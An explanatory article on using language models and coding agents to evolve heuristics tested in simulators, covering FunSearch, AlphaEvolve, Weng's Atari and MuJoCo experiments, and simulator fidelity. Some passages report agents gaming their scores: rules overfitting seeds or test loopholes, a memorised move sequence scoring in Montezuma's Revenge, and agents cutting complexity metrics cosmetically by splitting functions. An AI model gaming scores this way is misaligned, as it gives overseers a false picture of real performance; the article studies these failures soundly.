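# Improving agent-written heuristics by testing them in simulators

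## What is the improvement loop, and where does it come from?

A heuristic is a decision rule, written as readable code, that quickly gives a usable answer without guaranteeing the best one. Data centres use heuristics to choose which machine takes the next job, and caches use them to choose which file to drop when space runs out. Engineers use heuristics when an exact solution would take too long to compute or would need information that won't arrive in time. Usually, an expert develops a good heuristic by writing a version, trying it, looking at where it does badly and writing another, which can take months.

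Since about 2023, researchers have been handing much of that work to language models. The model writes a rule as ordinary code. A simulator, which is software that imitates the system where the rule will run, tests and scores the rule, and the model uses the results to rewrite it. This repeated cycle is the improvement loop. The final product is a program rather than a neural network. It runs without the language model, and an engineer can at least read it.

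Online bin packing is the most common small test problem in this field. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before it sees the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual defaults are two simple rules. First-fit puts each item in the earliest-opened bin with room for it, and best-fit puts it in the fullest bin with room for it. Both rules are policies, meaning that they choose an action at each step based on the observations so far.

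### One turn of the loop

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025), a Berkeley account of AI-driven research on computer systems, splits the loop into five components: a prompt generator, a solution generator, an evaluator, storage and a solution selector. To write a bin-packing heuristic, for example, the prompt generator combines the problem statement, some of the simulator's code and a few earlier programs into a prompt. The solution generator sends the prompt to one or more language models and gets back a candidate, which is one version of the heuristic submitted for scoring. Here the candidate is a short function that takes the size of the new item and the space left in each bin, and returns a priority for each bin. Fixed code then puts the item in the bin with the highest priority.

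The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate, checks that it is valid and computes its score. Without the validity check, a program that packs 12 units into a bin of 10 would score well. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an early loop from Google DeepMind, which discarded any program that exceeded its time or memory limit or returned an invalid output. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) set stricter rules for agents that wrote controllers for simulated fluid flows. A valid controller could use only the public observations and rewards, and could not access the simulator's hidden state, load a trained neural network or alter the benchmark. The loop also recorded invalid attempts so that the agent could see what had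 already failed the check.

A candidate that passes then runs on a set of instances. An instance is one test case, which here is a sequence of items. In other problems it may be a recorded workload, a game against one opponent, or an episode with a fixed random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random events, so that the run can be repeated exactly). The evaluator combines the results into a score, usually by averaging. Storage keeps the program with its outputs, score and any comments from the evaluator. The selector then picks stored programs, often from a whole population and not just the current best, and the prompt generator includes them in the model's next prompt.

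The loop stops when someone likes the result, the budget runs out, or the researcher gives up. Cheng and colleagues also describe an outer loop, in which a person reviews the candidates and adjusts the instructions. The inner loop automates designing and evaluating solutions, which take about 40% of a project's time according to their survey of more than 30 systems researchers. People still choose the problem and build the evaluator.

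Most of these loops use a simulator even where the real system exists, because the real code is often too long for a language model to process at once and a simulated run can be orders of magnitude faster. That speed matters a great deal when most candidates are bad. Most of the Berkeley case studies took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars.

### What the loop maximises

Garnier and colleagues state the goal of the search as a formula:

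c⋆ ∈ arg max 𝔼[ J(c; e, s) ], over all programs c in V

The loop searches for the valid program with the highest expected score. V is the set of valid programs, e is an environment drawn from the family of interest, s is a random seed, J is the score of program c on one run with that environment and seed, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and seeds.

No loop computes that average exactly. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines its target as a heuristic's expected performance and estimates it by the mean over a dataset of instances, which is standard practice. This mean is a proxy score, the number that the loop computes and optimises. The true objective is the performance that the designer wants, on cases and under conditions beyond the benchmark. The two can differ because the instances are unrepresentative, because the simulator is wrong, or because J leaves out something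 the designer cares about. Deciding what J should include is difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer the search towards valid solutions.

A small example shows the effect of the instances. The bins have capacity 10, and the items 5, 7, 3, 5 arrive in that order. Under either rule, the first 5 opens one bin and the 7 opens another. First-fit then puts the 3 beside the 5, because that bin was opened first, which leaves gaps of 2 and 3. The last 5 fits in neither, so first-fit needs three bins. Best-fit puts the 3 beside the 7, which fills that bin exactly, and the last 5 beside the first 5, so it needs only two bins.

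If the items are 5, 6, 3, 4, 2, the first two again get a bin each. First-fit puts the 3 with the 5, the 4 with the 6, and the 2 in the remaining gap, which fills both bins. Best-fit puts the 3 with the 6, where the gap is tighter, and the 4 with the 5. This leaves 1 unit free in each bin, so the 2 needs a third bin.

Suppose a share p of all incoming sequences look like 5, 7, 3, 5 and the rest look like 5, 6, 3, 4, 2. First-fit uses 2 + p bins on average and best-fit uses 3 − p, so best-fit is better when p is above one half and first-fit is better when p is below it. A benchmark containing one sequence of each kind would score them equally, at an average of 2.5 bins. The choice of instances therefore determines which rule scores better, and a loop that rewrites its rule hundreds of times will drift towards rules that score well on the chosen instances.

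### From genetic programming to coding agents

The idea is older than language models. Genetic programming mutates and recombines programs at random, scores the offspring and keeps the good ones. Researchers on hyper-heuristics, which are search procedures whose output is itself a heuristic, applied this method to problems such as bin packing. By 2023, hyper-heuristics had already matched first-fit and best-fit on generated instances, and versions with a memory of past items had beaten best-fit, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge. The older methods were limited because an expert had to specify the building blocks and permitted mutations for each problem, and the search could not go beyond them.

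FunSearch, published in December 2023, replaced random mutation with a language model. The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, preferably a skeleton in which only the critical function can change. Each prompt includes two earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and the model writes the next one. The model was small and fast, and the results took on the order of a million samples. In pure mathematics, the search found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. This was larger than any such set known before, though only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

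For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from best-fit and measured each rule's excess, the percentage of bins it used beyond a lower bound on the fewest possible. On the smallest of four standard datasets, the evolved rule had an excess of 5.30%, against 5.81% for best-fit. On the largest, it had 2.47% against 4.94%. A different rule, evolved for item sizes from a Weibull distribution (a family of curves that matches many real scheduling workloads), had an excess of 0.68% with 5,000 items, against 3.98% for best-fit.

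*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines why these rules work. In the standard datasets, items range in size from 20 to 100 and bins hold 150. The rule for these datasets accepts a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units free, and otherwise takes the first bin that would keep more than 21. It never leaves a gap between those sizes. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15, for example, could never be filled. The rule beats best-fit only over long sequences. With fewer than 90 items, best-fit does better on average.

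The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. One line subtracts from each bin's score the score of its neighbour in the list, and Herrmann and Pallez had to work out the effect by experiment. The rule turned out to follow roughly the same principle. They then wrote that principle as a rule with two adjustable thresholds, tuned it in minutes on a laptop, and beat the evolved rules by an average of 0.71% and 0.12% on the distributions those rules were evolved for. They take this as evidence against any "mathematical discovery" in the bin-packing case. They seem right, but the result also supports the loop as an engineering tool, because they found the simple rule by studying the evolved ones and concede that knowing a better rule than best-fit existed may have helped.

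*Evolution of Heuristics*, from 2024, cut the cost. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, stored each candidate as a short description of its idea in plain language together with the code. Five kinds of prompt asked the model, GPT-3.5, for something as different as possible from the parents, for a new variation on their common idea, for a modification, for new parameter values, or for a simplification. About 2,000 queries were enough, against FunSearch's million. The descriptions seem to have mattered: over three runs on the 5,000-item Weibull instances, the average excess was 2.57% when the search used code alone and 0.66% when it used both. Liu and colleagues also tested the finished rules on six sets of Weibull instances, with these results:

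| Items and bin capacity | Best-fit | FunSearch's rule | Evolution of Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 5,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |
| 5,000 items, capacity 500 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 items, capacity 500 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% |

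The figures are excess bins, so lower is better. Both searches used 5,000-item instances with a capacity of 100. Each row covers only five instances, so the small differences mean little. The gap is not small, however, on short sequences with larger bins, where FunSearch's rule falls behind best-fit.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested much more widely in *Beyond the Hype*, using 6,064 instances from twelve datasets. Best-fit came first overall. FunSearch's rule for the standard datasets came second, and its Weibull rule came last on all twelve. Most of those datasets are very different from the instances used to develop the Weibull rule, so the result partly reflects testing it on problems it wasn't developed for. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on where the rule will be used, but anyone who used it as a general replacement for best-fit would have got worse results.

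AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves whole files, while FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's core as six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent program and some others for inspiration, build a prompt, ask the model for an edit, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and add the result to the database. The system differs from FunSearch mostly in scale. An evaluation may take hours on specialised chips, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on a single processor. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of model samples instead of millions, and it benefits from stronger models, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

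It also reached production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling heuristic from the system had been running in the company's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports cache replacement policies found in two days, which had previously taken people months. The company reported these figures about its own systems, but unlike the bin-packing results, they concern rules in daily use. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026.

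By 2026 the loop no longer required a dedicated evolutionary system. Cheng and colleagues already counted coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor as instances of it, and Garnier and colleagues ran theirs with general coding agents, mainly GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, with Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro for comparison. In FunSearch, the surrounding program chose what the model saw, and the model filled in a function body. A coding agent opens the logs itself, decides which run to look at and edits whatever part of the controller seems to be at fault. Jiayi Weng, whose own experiments work this way, calls it heuristic learning. Weng's main argument in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) is that many hand-written rules were useful but took too much work to maintain, and that coding agents reduce that work.

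## How does a coding agent turn a failed run into a better rule?

Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs game environments for reinforcement learning, and came to heuristic learning while looking for a way to check that the games still behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, but a short program that played reasonably well would do. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng describes first simply asking Codex, running GPT-5.4, for a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout. The resulting program was mediocre, and its low score didn't show whether it had misread the screen, confused the controls or followed a bad plan.

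Weng then changed the task. Codex now had to test the controls, write code to read the state of the game, write a policy, play full episodes, log every trial, make videos and look for the failure before editing anything. The resulting policy reached the maximum score in Breakout, and the log records what went wrong before each improvement.

### Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The game has two walls worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864. Codex first found the colours of the paddle, ball and bricks in the image. It then compared their positions with the console's 128 bytes of memory to find which bytes stored them. The policy uses the ball's position and speed to calculate where it will come down, including rebounds off the side walls, with a few lines of geometry, and moves the paddle there.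 The first version scored 99, and removing an aiming offset raised the score to 387.

At a score of 387, the paddle was already returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Codex found this loop by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps of the trace (the step-by-step record of the run). Someone who saw only the score might have kept tuning the accuracy of the returns. Codex instead made the policy aim slightly off target when the score stalls. After 1,024 steps without a reward, the policy shifts the paddle 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then 12 to the other, then 6 each way, changing every 256 steps. The ball then comes off the paddle differently and leaves its loop, which raised the score to 507.

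The policy next failed on fast balls that had already dropped to the paddle's height. It aimed for where the ball would be six steps later, which sent the paddle too far ahead. Codex added a case for these balls that looks only three steps ahead, and the score rose to 839.

The last 25 points were harder, partly because the earlier fix had become a problem. Late in the game, the loop-breaking offset pulled the paddle away from balls that it needed to return. Codex therefore made the offset shrink as the ball approaches, once the first wall is gone:

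offset used = full offset × min(1, n / 8), where n is the number of steps until the ball reaches the paddle

A 12-pixel offset shrinks to 6 pixels when the ball is four steps away and to zero at contact. Codex also added a 2-pixel correction for the one-step delay between a command and the paddle's movement. It had tried dead zones, different serves and longer lookahead, among other things, many of which had no effect. The final version scored 864 in each of three episodes.

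Weng published commands that reproduce the scores of 387, 507 and 839 by switching on the loop breaker and then the fast-ball case. These results are good evidence that the two changes caused the increases, although each command plays only one episode with one random seed.

Codex later replaced the memory reader with one that used only the screen image. That version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven episodes and 14,504 steps. Codex had already used the game's memory to work out the geometry, the loop breaker and the late release, so those steps cover only the switch to reading the screen. Weng warns against treating them as the number needed to learn Breakout from images.

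*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar repair in Pong. A language model rewrote a game controller after every episode, using that episode's trace and score. One losing controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's expected position five steps ahead and reduced the permitted error from 8 pixels to 4. In the next episode, the score rose from −8 to +18. The Pong controller needed to look further ahead, while the Breakout policy had been looking too far ahead, a difference that a trace can reveal but a score alone can't.

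Most revisions still fail to match the best earlier controller from the same run. Ahmed and colleagues found this in 72% of 360 Atari episodes, and in 28% the score fell by more than a quarter from the episode just before. Every revision ran without crashing, but the model was replacing good logic with worse logic. Ahmed and colleagues' loop therefore keeps a retained champion, the best-scoring candidate so far. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, which adopts Weng's definition of heuristic learning for competitive games.

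### Ant

Ant is a harder case than Breakout, where the geometry is simple and a person can see the mistake on video. In this standard task from the MuJoCo physics simulator, a program drives the eight joints of a four-legged body and earns reward mainly by moving forward. Weng ruled out neural networks and asked for records that others could reproduce, but suggested no method.

Codex started with a rhythmic gait. Each leg followed a repeating wave, with the left and right legs out of step, and a simple controller pushed every joint towards its target angle. This gait scored an average of 2,292 over five random seeds. Codex raised the score to 3,162 by adding feedback on the body's heading, retuning the speeds and using a more detailed wave. A broad search over the gait's parameters did not reliably beat the existing gait, so Codex stopped tuning and switched to a different kind of program.

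The new policy keeps the gait and plans small corrections to it. At every step it generates several dozen short sequences of corrections, runs each one in its own copy of the simulator, and scores the results. It applies only the first correction from the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The first version planned six steps ahead with 32 sequences and scored 3,636. Codex then tuned the planner, made each search start from the unfinished part of the previous plan, sped up the gait and allowed larger corrections. Adding a term for the speed at the end of each plan and making the gait adapt to the body's speed brought the score to 6,146.

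That was a single episode. Weng's rerun over five episodes averaged 6,006, with a low of 5,777 and a high of 6,146. Weng places this in the range of common results from deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect more reward. A similar planner averaged 11,837 over five episodes in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, and Weng also places that result in the common range for deep reinforcement learning.

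The comparison makes the heuristic look better than it is. The log records 106,300 environment steps for the whole Ant search, but this excludes the planner's simulations. For each real step, one configuration simulated 48 sequences of eight steps, or 384 steps in total. Testing it for five episodes of 1,000 steps therefore took about 1.9 million simulated steps, but the log includes only the 5,000 real ones. The finished policy also needs an accurate simulation of the physics whenever it runs. A trained neural network usually doesn't need one, and one may not be available for a real robot.

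Access to the simulator does not explain everything, though. Ahmed and colleagues report that a published planner using the true simulator scored only 1,305 on Ant, well below the 3,162 that Codex's gait scored before any planning. The starting gait seems to matter a lot. Ahmed and colleagues' own Ant controller, which does no planning, reached 1,004, but they point out that Ant also gives a bonus for every step survived, so a controller can score that much while hardly moving. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) found that controllers written by Gemini 3 Pro fell behind reinforcement learning on a set of MuJoCo tasks. These setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that code without planning is weak at controlling joints directly.

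### What the agent maintains

By the end of these experiments, the policy was one file among many in what Weng calls a heuristic system. The system also includes tests, videos, replays, the code that reads the game's state, and a log of every trial's score, step count and settings, with a note on each. A record of failed approaches keeps the agent from trying them again. The tests and replays guard against repairs that break something the policy could already do.

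Separating the state reader from the policy was useful in more than one game. In a simple task from VizDoom, a first-person shooter environment, the player has to pick up a medical kit at the right moment. Weng first gave the policy detailed information about objects to find out how high the behaviour could score, and it scored about 1.01. The final version, which had to find the kit on the screen by its brightness and shape, averaged 0.94 over ten seeds, though its worst run scored 0.29. In a harder VizDoom battle, early versions used the map, information about hidden objects and special cases for particular seeds. The final version has none of these and relies on the screen and public values such as health and ammunition.

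Weng compares this system with deep reinforcement learning. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a set of network weights, the feedback is mostly a fixed reward, and each update changes the weights slightly in the direction that should increase the reward. In heuristic learning, the policy is code, the agent can learn from anything it can read, including failed tests, videos and comments from people, and a single edit can replace the whole strategy. Weng expects such policies to be easier to explain and to need less experience in the environment. Old abilities can be stored as tests. Rules can still overfit to particular seeds or to loopholes in a test, but simplifying them and testing on many seeds should limit this.

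The Breakout policy fits this description well because an engineer can give the reason for each rule in a sentence. The Ant policy fits it less well. An engineer can read how it plans, but its choice of a particular movement depends on dozens of simulated futures.

### Is maintenance really cheaper?

Weng's larger claim is that rules once treated as throwaway patches may become worth keeping, because a coding agent can read the failure, edit the rule and rerun the tests at any hour. Upkeep was a serious burden for the large systems of hand-written rules that companies built in the 1980s. XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year. In the usual pattern Weng describes, a rule added for one case breaks another, someone patches that, and eventually people are afraid to delete any of the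 rules.

There may still be a limit to how much code an agent can maintain. Weng uses "coupling complexity" to mean the number of states, rules, tests and past constraints that one edit has to take into account. Line count is a poor guide to it. In Weng's example, a 500-line policy with clean modules, good tests and clear logs may be easier to maintain than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other. Weng's working hypotheses are that a stronger model can handle more coupling and that better tests let the same model handle more. The experiments do not vary model strength or test quality separately.

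A system that only accumulates patches will eventually exceed what its agent can handle, so Weng wants the agent both to add what it learns from new failures and to regularly combine old patches into simpler rules. Agents tend to neglect the second job, judging by *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 coding agents to build programs and then extend their own code to meet a series of new requirements. Complexity became more concentrated in already complex functions in 77% of the runs, and the average cost of each stage more than doubled between the start and the end. This concentration was also about twice as high in the agents' code as in 473 open-source projects. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline.

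GPT-5.4, the model in Weng's experiments, passed every test at only 10.7% of the stages. Newer models have not done much better. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest figure on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.33%.

This is evidence against the idea that maintenance takes little effort, but *SlopCodeBench* is a harsher test than Weng's loop. Its agents never saw the tests and began each stage without the earlier conversation, whereas Codex could see its scores, its videos and its list of failed ideas. Measurement does seem to help. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a short report after each edit, naming the functions that had become too complex. On the same benchmark, the share of complexity in GPT-6 Luna's code that came from highly complex functions fell from about 70% to under 1%.

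Part of that drop is cosmetic, because an agent can produce it by splitting a long function into pieces. When Chapados and colleagues merged the single-use pieces back together, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the four models. Total branching did fall by 14% to 21% for those models, so the code was somewhat simpler. They found no detectable change in how many hidden tests the programs passed. An agent can therefore simplify code when told where to look, but nobody has yet shown that this makes its later repairs better or reduces the work they take.

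### Forgetting in code

Neural networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites an old ability. Weng argues that heuristic learning avoids part of this problem because an old ability can stay in the code, protected by a test. Weng also lists ways forgetting can happen in code. A new rule can break an old case, a change to shared code can break whatever depends on it, and a bad note can keep misleading the agent.

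In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how much rewriting for a new job can hurt performance on an earlier one. They used two published methods in which an agent rewrites the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and control code, while the model stays fixed. With one method, the rewritten software solved 94% of a sample of bug-fixing tasks. After five more rounds of rewriting for a different job, adding new features, it solved 32% of them. When the second job was writing tests, the losses on bug fixing were 98% and 100% for the two methods.

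The total loss came from a check that the agent had added for the test-writing job. The check rejected any submission that changed files other than tests, but fixing a bug requires changing other files. When Zhao and colleagues added such a check to the best bug-fixing version, its score fell from 96% to zero. Conflicting checks of this kind accounted for 87% of the tasks that the software could once do but no longer could.

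So code can also lose old skills, and a single edit can erase one completely. But the rewriting methods judged each new version only on the current job, without the tests from the previous job that Weng recommends, so the result is weak evidence of how well those tests would protect old skills. Being able to read the cause is still a considerable advantage over a neural network, since an engineer could find that check and limit it to the test-writing job.

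An agent may also have good reason to discard earlier work. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) tracks the files that a coding agent wrote while playing puzzle games without instructions. Each new level was effectively a new task, and the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a level change. When it rewrote a script, it tended to keep the general rules of the game and drop the details of the old level. In one game, the new simulator kept five functions that described the rules and replaced four that described the previous level. This is close to what Weng means by folding old patches into simpler rules. Discarding work was safe because the agent could reconstruct anything it needed from a complete log of the game.

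The agent treated its written notes differently, adding to them without ever removing a claim that had turned out to be wrong. The worst mistakes came from values that were correct on one game level and wrong on the next. The agent fixed this by turning the hard-coded number into a parameter, so that the script would not run without the current value. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey that discusses Weng's proposal, identifies false memories and overfitted skills as the main maintenance problem for systems of this kind. The puzzle-game notes are a good example of false memories.

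### The 342 unattended runs

Weng paid close attention to Breakout and Ant. To test the method without that attention, Weng ran it on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and nobody gave hints during the runs. Each game had three runs in which the policy took the screen as input and three in which it could read the console's memory, for 342 runs in total.

The instructions prohibited the agent from training a neural network or reading the game's source code, tests or hidden state. It had a budget of 20 million frames and was not allowed to stop early if progress stalled. Every step it used for probing or debugging counted towards its total. After each new best score, it had to simplify the code and check that the score held up, which made Weng's second maintenance job part of the loop.

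Atari scores vary hugely between games, so researchers put them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (program's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

A program that plays at random gets 0 and one that matches the human reference gets 1. Weng compared the median over the games with two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. At about 1 million steps, the heuristics had a median of 0.32 from the screen and 0.26 from memory, clearly above both PPO curves. By about 10 million steps PPO had overtaken them:

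| Human-normalised median | Codex heuristics | OpenAI Baselines PPO2 | CleanRL PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen input, about 10 million steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Memory input, about 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Better input mode for each game, at the end | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Best single run for each game | 1.18 | not given | not given |

The last row, where the heuristics come out ahead, uses the best of six runs in every game, which raises the figure even if the runs differ only by luck. The 0.83 also involves some selection, since it uses whichever input mode did better in each game. The fairest reading is that the heuristics learned faster at first and ended up near PPO or slightly behind it. Results also varied widely between games, which the median doesn't show. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner, for example, while the heuristics did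 relatively well in Asterix, Bowling and Tennis.

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller test of six games. Their controllers beat PPO in all six when PPO had 100,000 steps. With 20 million steps, PPO won in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lost in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Weng's method, by contrast, reached the maximum score in Breakout. Ahmed and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for at most 20 episodes per run, while Codex could study videos and keep a long record of its trials. Either difference might explain the gap.

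Counting only environment steps favours the heuristics. Weng acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the computation used by an agent that reads logs, writes code and watches videos. This can be modest. Ahmed and colleagues counted 120 model calls and 487,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) across their six games. But their loop made only one call per episode, and a coding agent that works through 20 million frames of a single game could use far more. Without the figure for Weng's runs, we can't tell which method used less computation overall.

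The agent also starts with knowledge that PPO lacks, since GPT-5.4 had presumably read a great deal about Atari games and PPO begins with a random network. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their own version of this comparison intentionally asymmetric, and defend it because an engineer is free to use whichever method works. In one case their model reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, and they had to replace the maze. But their method matched or beat the best reinforcement learning result in 15 of 19 tasks, including randomly generated grid worlds that the model could not have seen, so recall of known solutions can't be the whole explanation.

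Other researchers have already applied the approach to new problems. Garnier and colleagues used it for their fluid-flow controllers, *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) applies it to clinical decision rules, and the agents in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) write and revise policies for cooperative games such as Hanabi. None of this work repeats the Atari experiment. Anyone can check the final policies with Weng's published scripts, but replicating the search would require running the agents again, preferably with other models, since Weng tested only GPT-5.4.

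### Montezuma's Revenge

The clearest failure in the batch was Montezuma's Revenge, even though the agent scored in it. The player must cross a room full of hazards and collect a key before earning any points, so a failed run gives very little information. An earlier search by Codex got closer to the key but never scored. One of the unattended runs then reached 400 points.

Its policy played 86 prepared blocks of moves in a fixed order over 1,769 steps, on one seed, and made almost no use of what was on the screen. The batch ran without sticky actions, a setting that makes the game repeat the previous move at random, so a memorised route can work when replayed. Weng cautions against treating the result as a general policy for the game. A general policy would need to detect when a jump had gone wrong and return to the route, and Weng thinks this requires reusable blocks of moves, search and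 long-term memory instead of a list of if-then rules.

Perception is another limit. Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, with pure Python code and no neural network. *Learning Beyond Gradients* therefore proposes combining neural networks with coded rules. In a robot, small networks would recognise objects and estimate their positions, while rules maintained by an agent would handle safety limits, recovery from errors and new experience. Engineers would periodically retrain the networks on data from those rules. Weng has not built this system, and leaves open how to retrain the networks on such specialised data without destabilising them.

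## What must the simulator and the score get right?

The memorised route in Montezuma's Revenge worked only because the game responded the same way every time. A loop gets all its information about the real system through the simulator and the score, so a mistake in either can end up in the heuristic.

### Fidelity

A simulator has to leave out most of the real system, or it would be as slow and complicated as the original. Cheng and colleagues recommend building each simulator for a single problem and including only the behaviour that affects it. Their simulator for spreading a language model's work across chips is 168 lines long.

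How much detail a simulator needs depends partly on the candidate heuristics. In the same study, the simulator for scheduling database transactions assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. That works for rules that order transactions by how much they conflict, but it would be useless for judging a rule that runs slow operations first, because all operations take equally long.

During the search, the simulator mainly needs to rank candidates correctly. We can write its score for a candidate c as the true performance plus an error:

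S(c) = T(c) + b(c)

The error b can change the ranking of candidates only if it differs between them. Suppose heuristic A would score 80 in the real system and B would score 75, but the simulator overrates A by 2 points and B by 10. Their simulated scores are then 82 and 85, so the loop keeps B, the worse heuristic.

*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much these errors vary by testing traffic controllers in a fast simulator and then, without retraining, in a more realistic one called SUMO. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had the highest throughput in the fast simulator but lost 10.1% of it in SUMO, while one based on the language model Qwen3-8B lost 6.4%. The controllers' ranking in the fast simulator did not fully predict their ranking in SUMO.

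Sometimes the real system is fast enough to test candidates on directly. When AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks, Novikov and colleagues timed each candidate on the actual chips. They ran the search on half of the matrix shapes collected from users and kept the other half for testing.

### Speed and cheap screening

More often, the full test is too slow to run on every candidate. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detailed network simulator that takes 11 to 27 hours to simulate five seconds of traffic among 6,144 machines. Testing 100 candidates one after another would take 46 to 112 days.

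Researchers usually test programs in stages. AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small scale to catch faulty code, then on increasingly difficult test cases, and drops it once its results stop looking promising. For computer systems, Cheng and colleagues suggest a longer sequence that starts with a simple cost formula, moves through increasingly detailed simulators, and ends with the real system.

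If the screening test takes s units of compute, the full test takes F, and a share p of candidates pass the screen, the average compute per candidate is s + pF. If the screen takes 5% as much compute as the full test and passes one candidate in ten, the average is 0.15F, so the same compute budget covers more than six times as many candidates as running the full test on all of them.

*Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) screened candidates this way when evolving a scheduler for cloud jobs with deadlines. The scheduler chooses between reliable machines and much cheaper "spot" machines, which the provider can withdraw at any time. The search scored candidates on a fixed 5% sample of 21,600 simulated cases, and the final comparison used all 21,600. In that comparison, the winner's savings over a simple greedy rule were nearly 4.9 times those of Uniform Progress, the best published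 rule.

A screening test does harm when it favours a different kind of heuristic from the full test. FunSearch's bin-packing rule for the standard datasets beats best-fit only over long sequences, so a loop that screened candidates on short sequences to save time could have discarded it.

### Representative workloads

The instances should resemble the cases the heuristic will handle, in roughly the same proportions. This is especially important in caching, where the best rule varies a lot between workloads. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 established caching algorithms on 106 recorded workloads, each from a different customer, and no algorithm was best on even half of them.

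*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, evolved each caching rule on a single recorded workload. Each of the eight rules matched or beat 14 standard algorithms on the workload it was evolved on. Results on other workloads from the same source were mixed. The rule that generalized best beat all 14 algorithms on 64% of the workloads in its dataset, and the one that generalized worst did so on only 14%.

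A narrow rule is fine if the engineer wants it for a single customer, but wider use requires more varied instances. Cheng and colleagues found that a cloud scheduler evolved on only one pattern of spot-machine availability did worse on unseen workloads, and that adding varied patterns reduced the problem.

An average can also hide many bad cases. Uniform Progress costs less than the greedy rule on average, but it costs more in 52% of the 21,600 cases. A designer who also cares how often a rule loses money has to include that in the score.

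### Validity checks

Some requirements have little to do with performance. A cache rule must not corrupt memory, and a network rule inside the Linux kernel must not crash the computer. Linux has a strict checker for small programs that users load into the kernel, and Dwivedula and colleagues used it to check 100 network congestion rules written by a language model. At first, 63 passed. Another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. These were mostly about decimal arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, and missing protection against division by zero.

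On an emulated network link, the rules that passed the checker used between 23% and 98% of the available capacity. The checker can show that a rule is safe to run, but a separate test is needed to measure how well it performs.

Ordinary testing is a weak substitute for such a checker. In the *Vulcan* experiments, a coding agent with free access to a cache simulator wrote ten heuristics. One had a bug that could free the same memory twice, which can crash a program, and no test triggered it. Dwivedula and colleagues therefore made the model write in Anvil, a small language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. An Anvil program can't free memory twice or run forever if the trusted functions it calls are sound.

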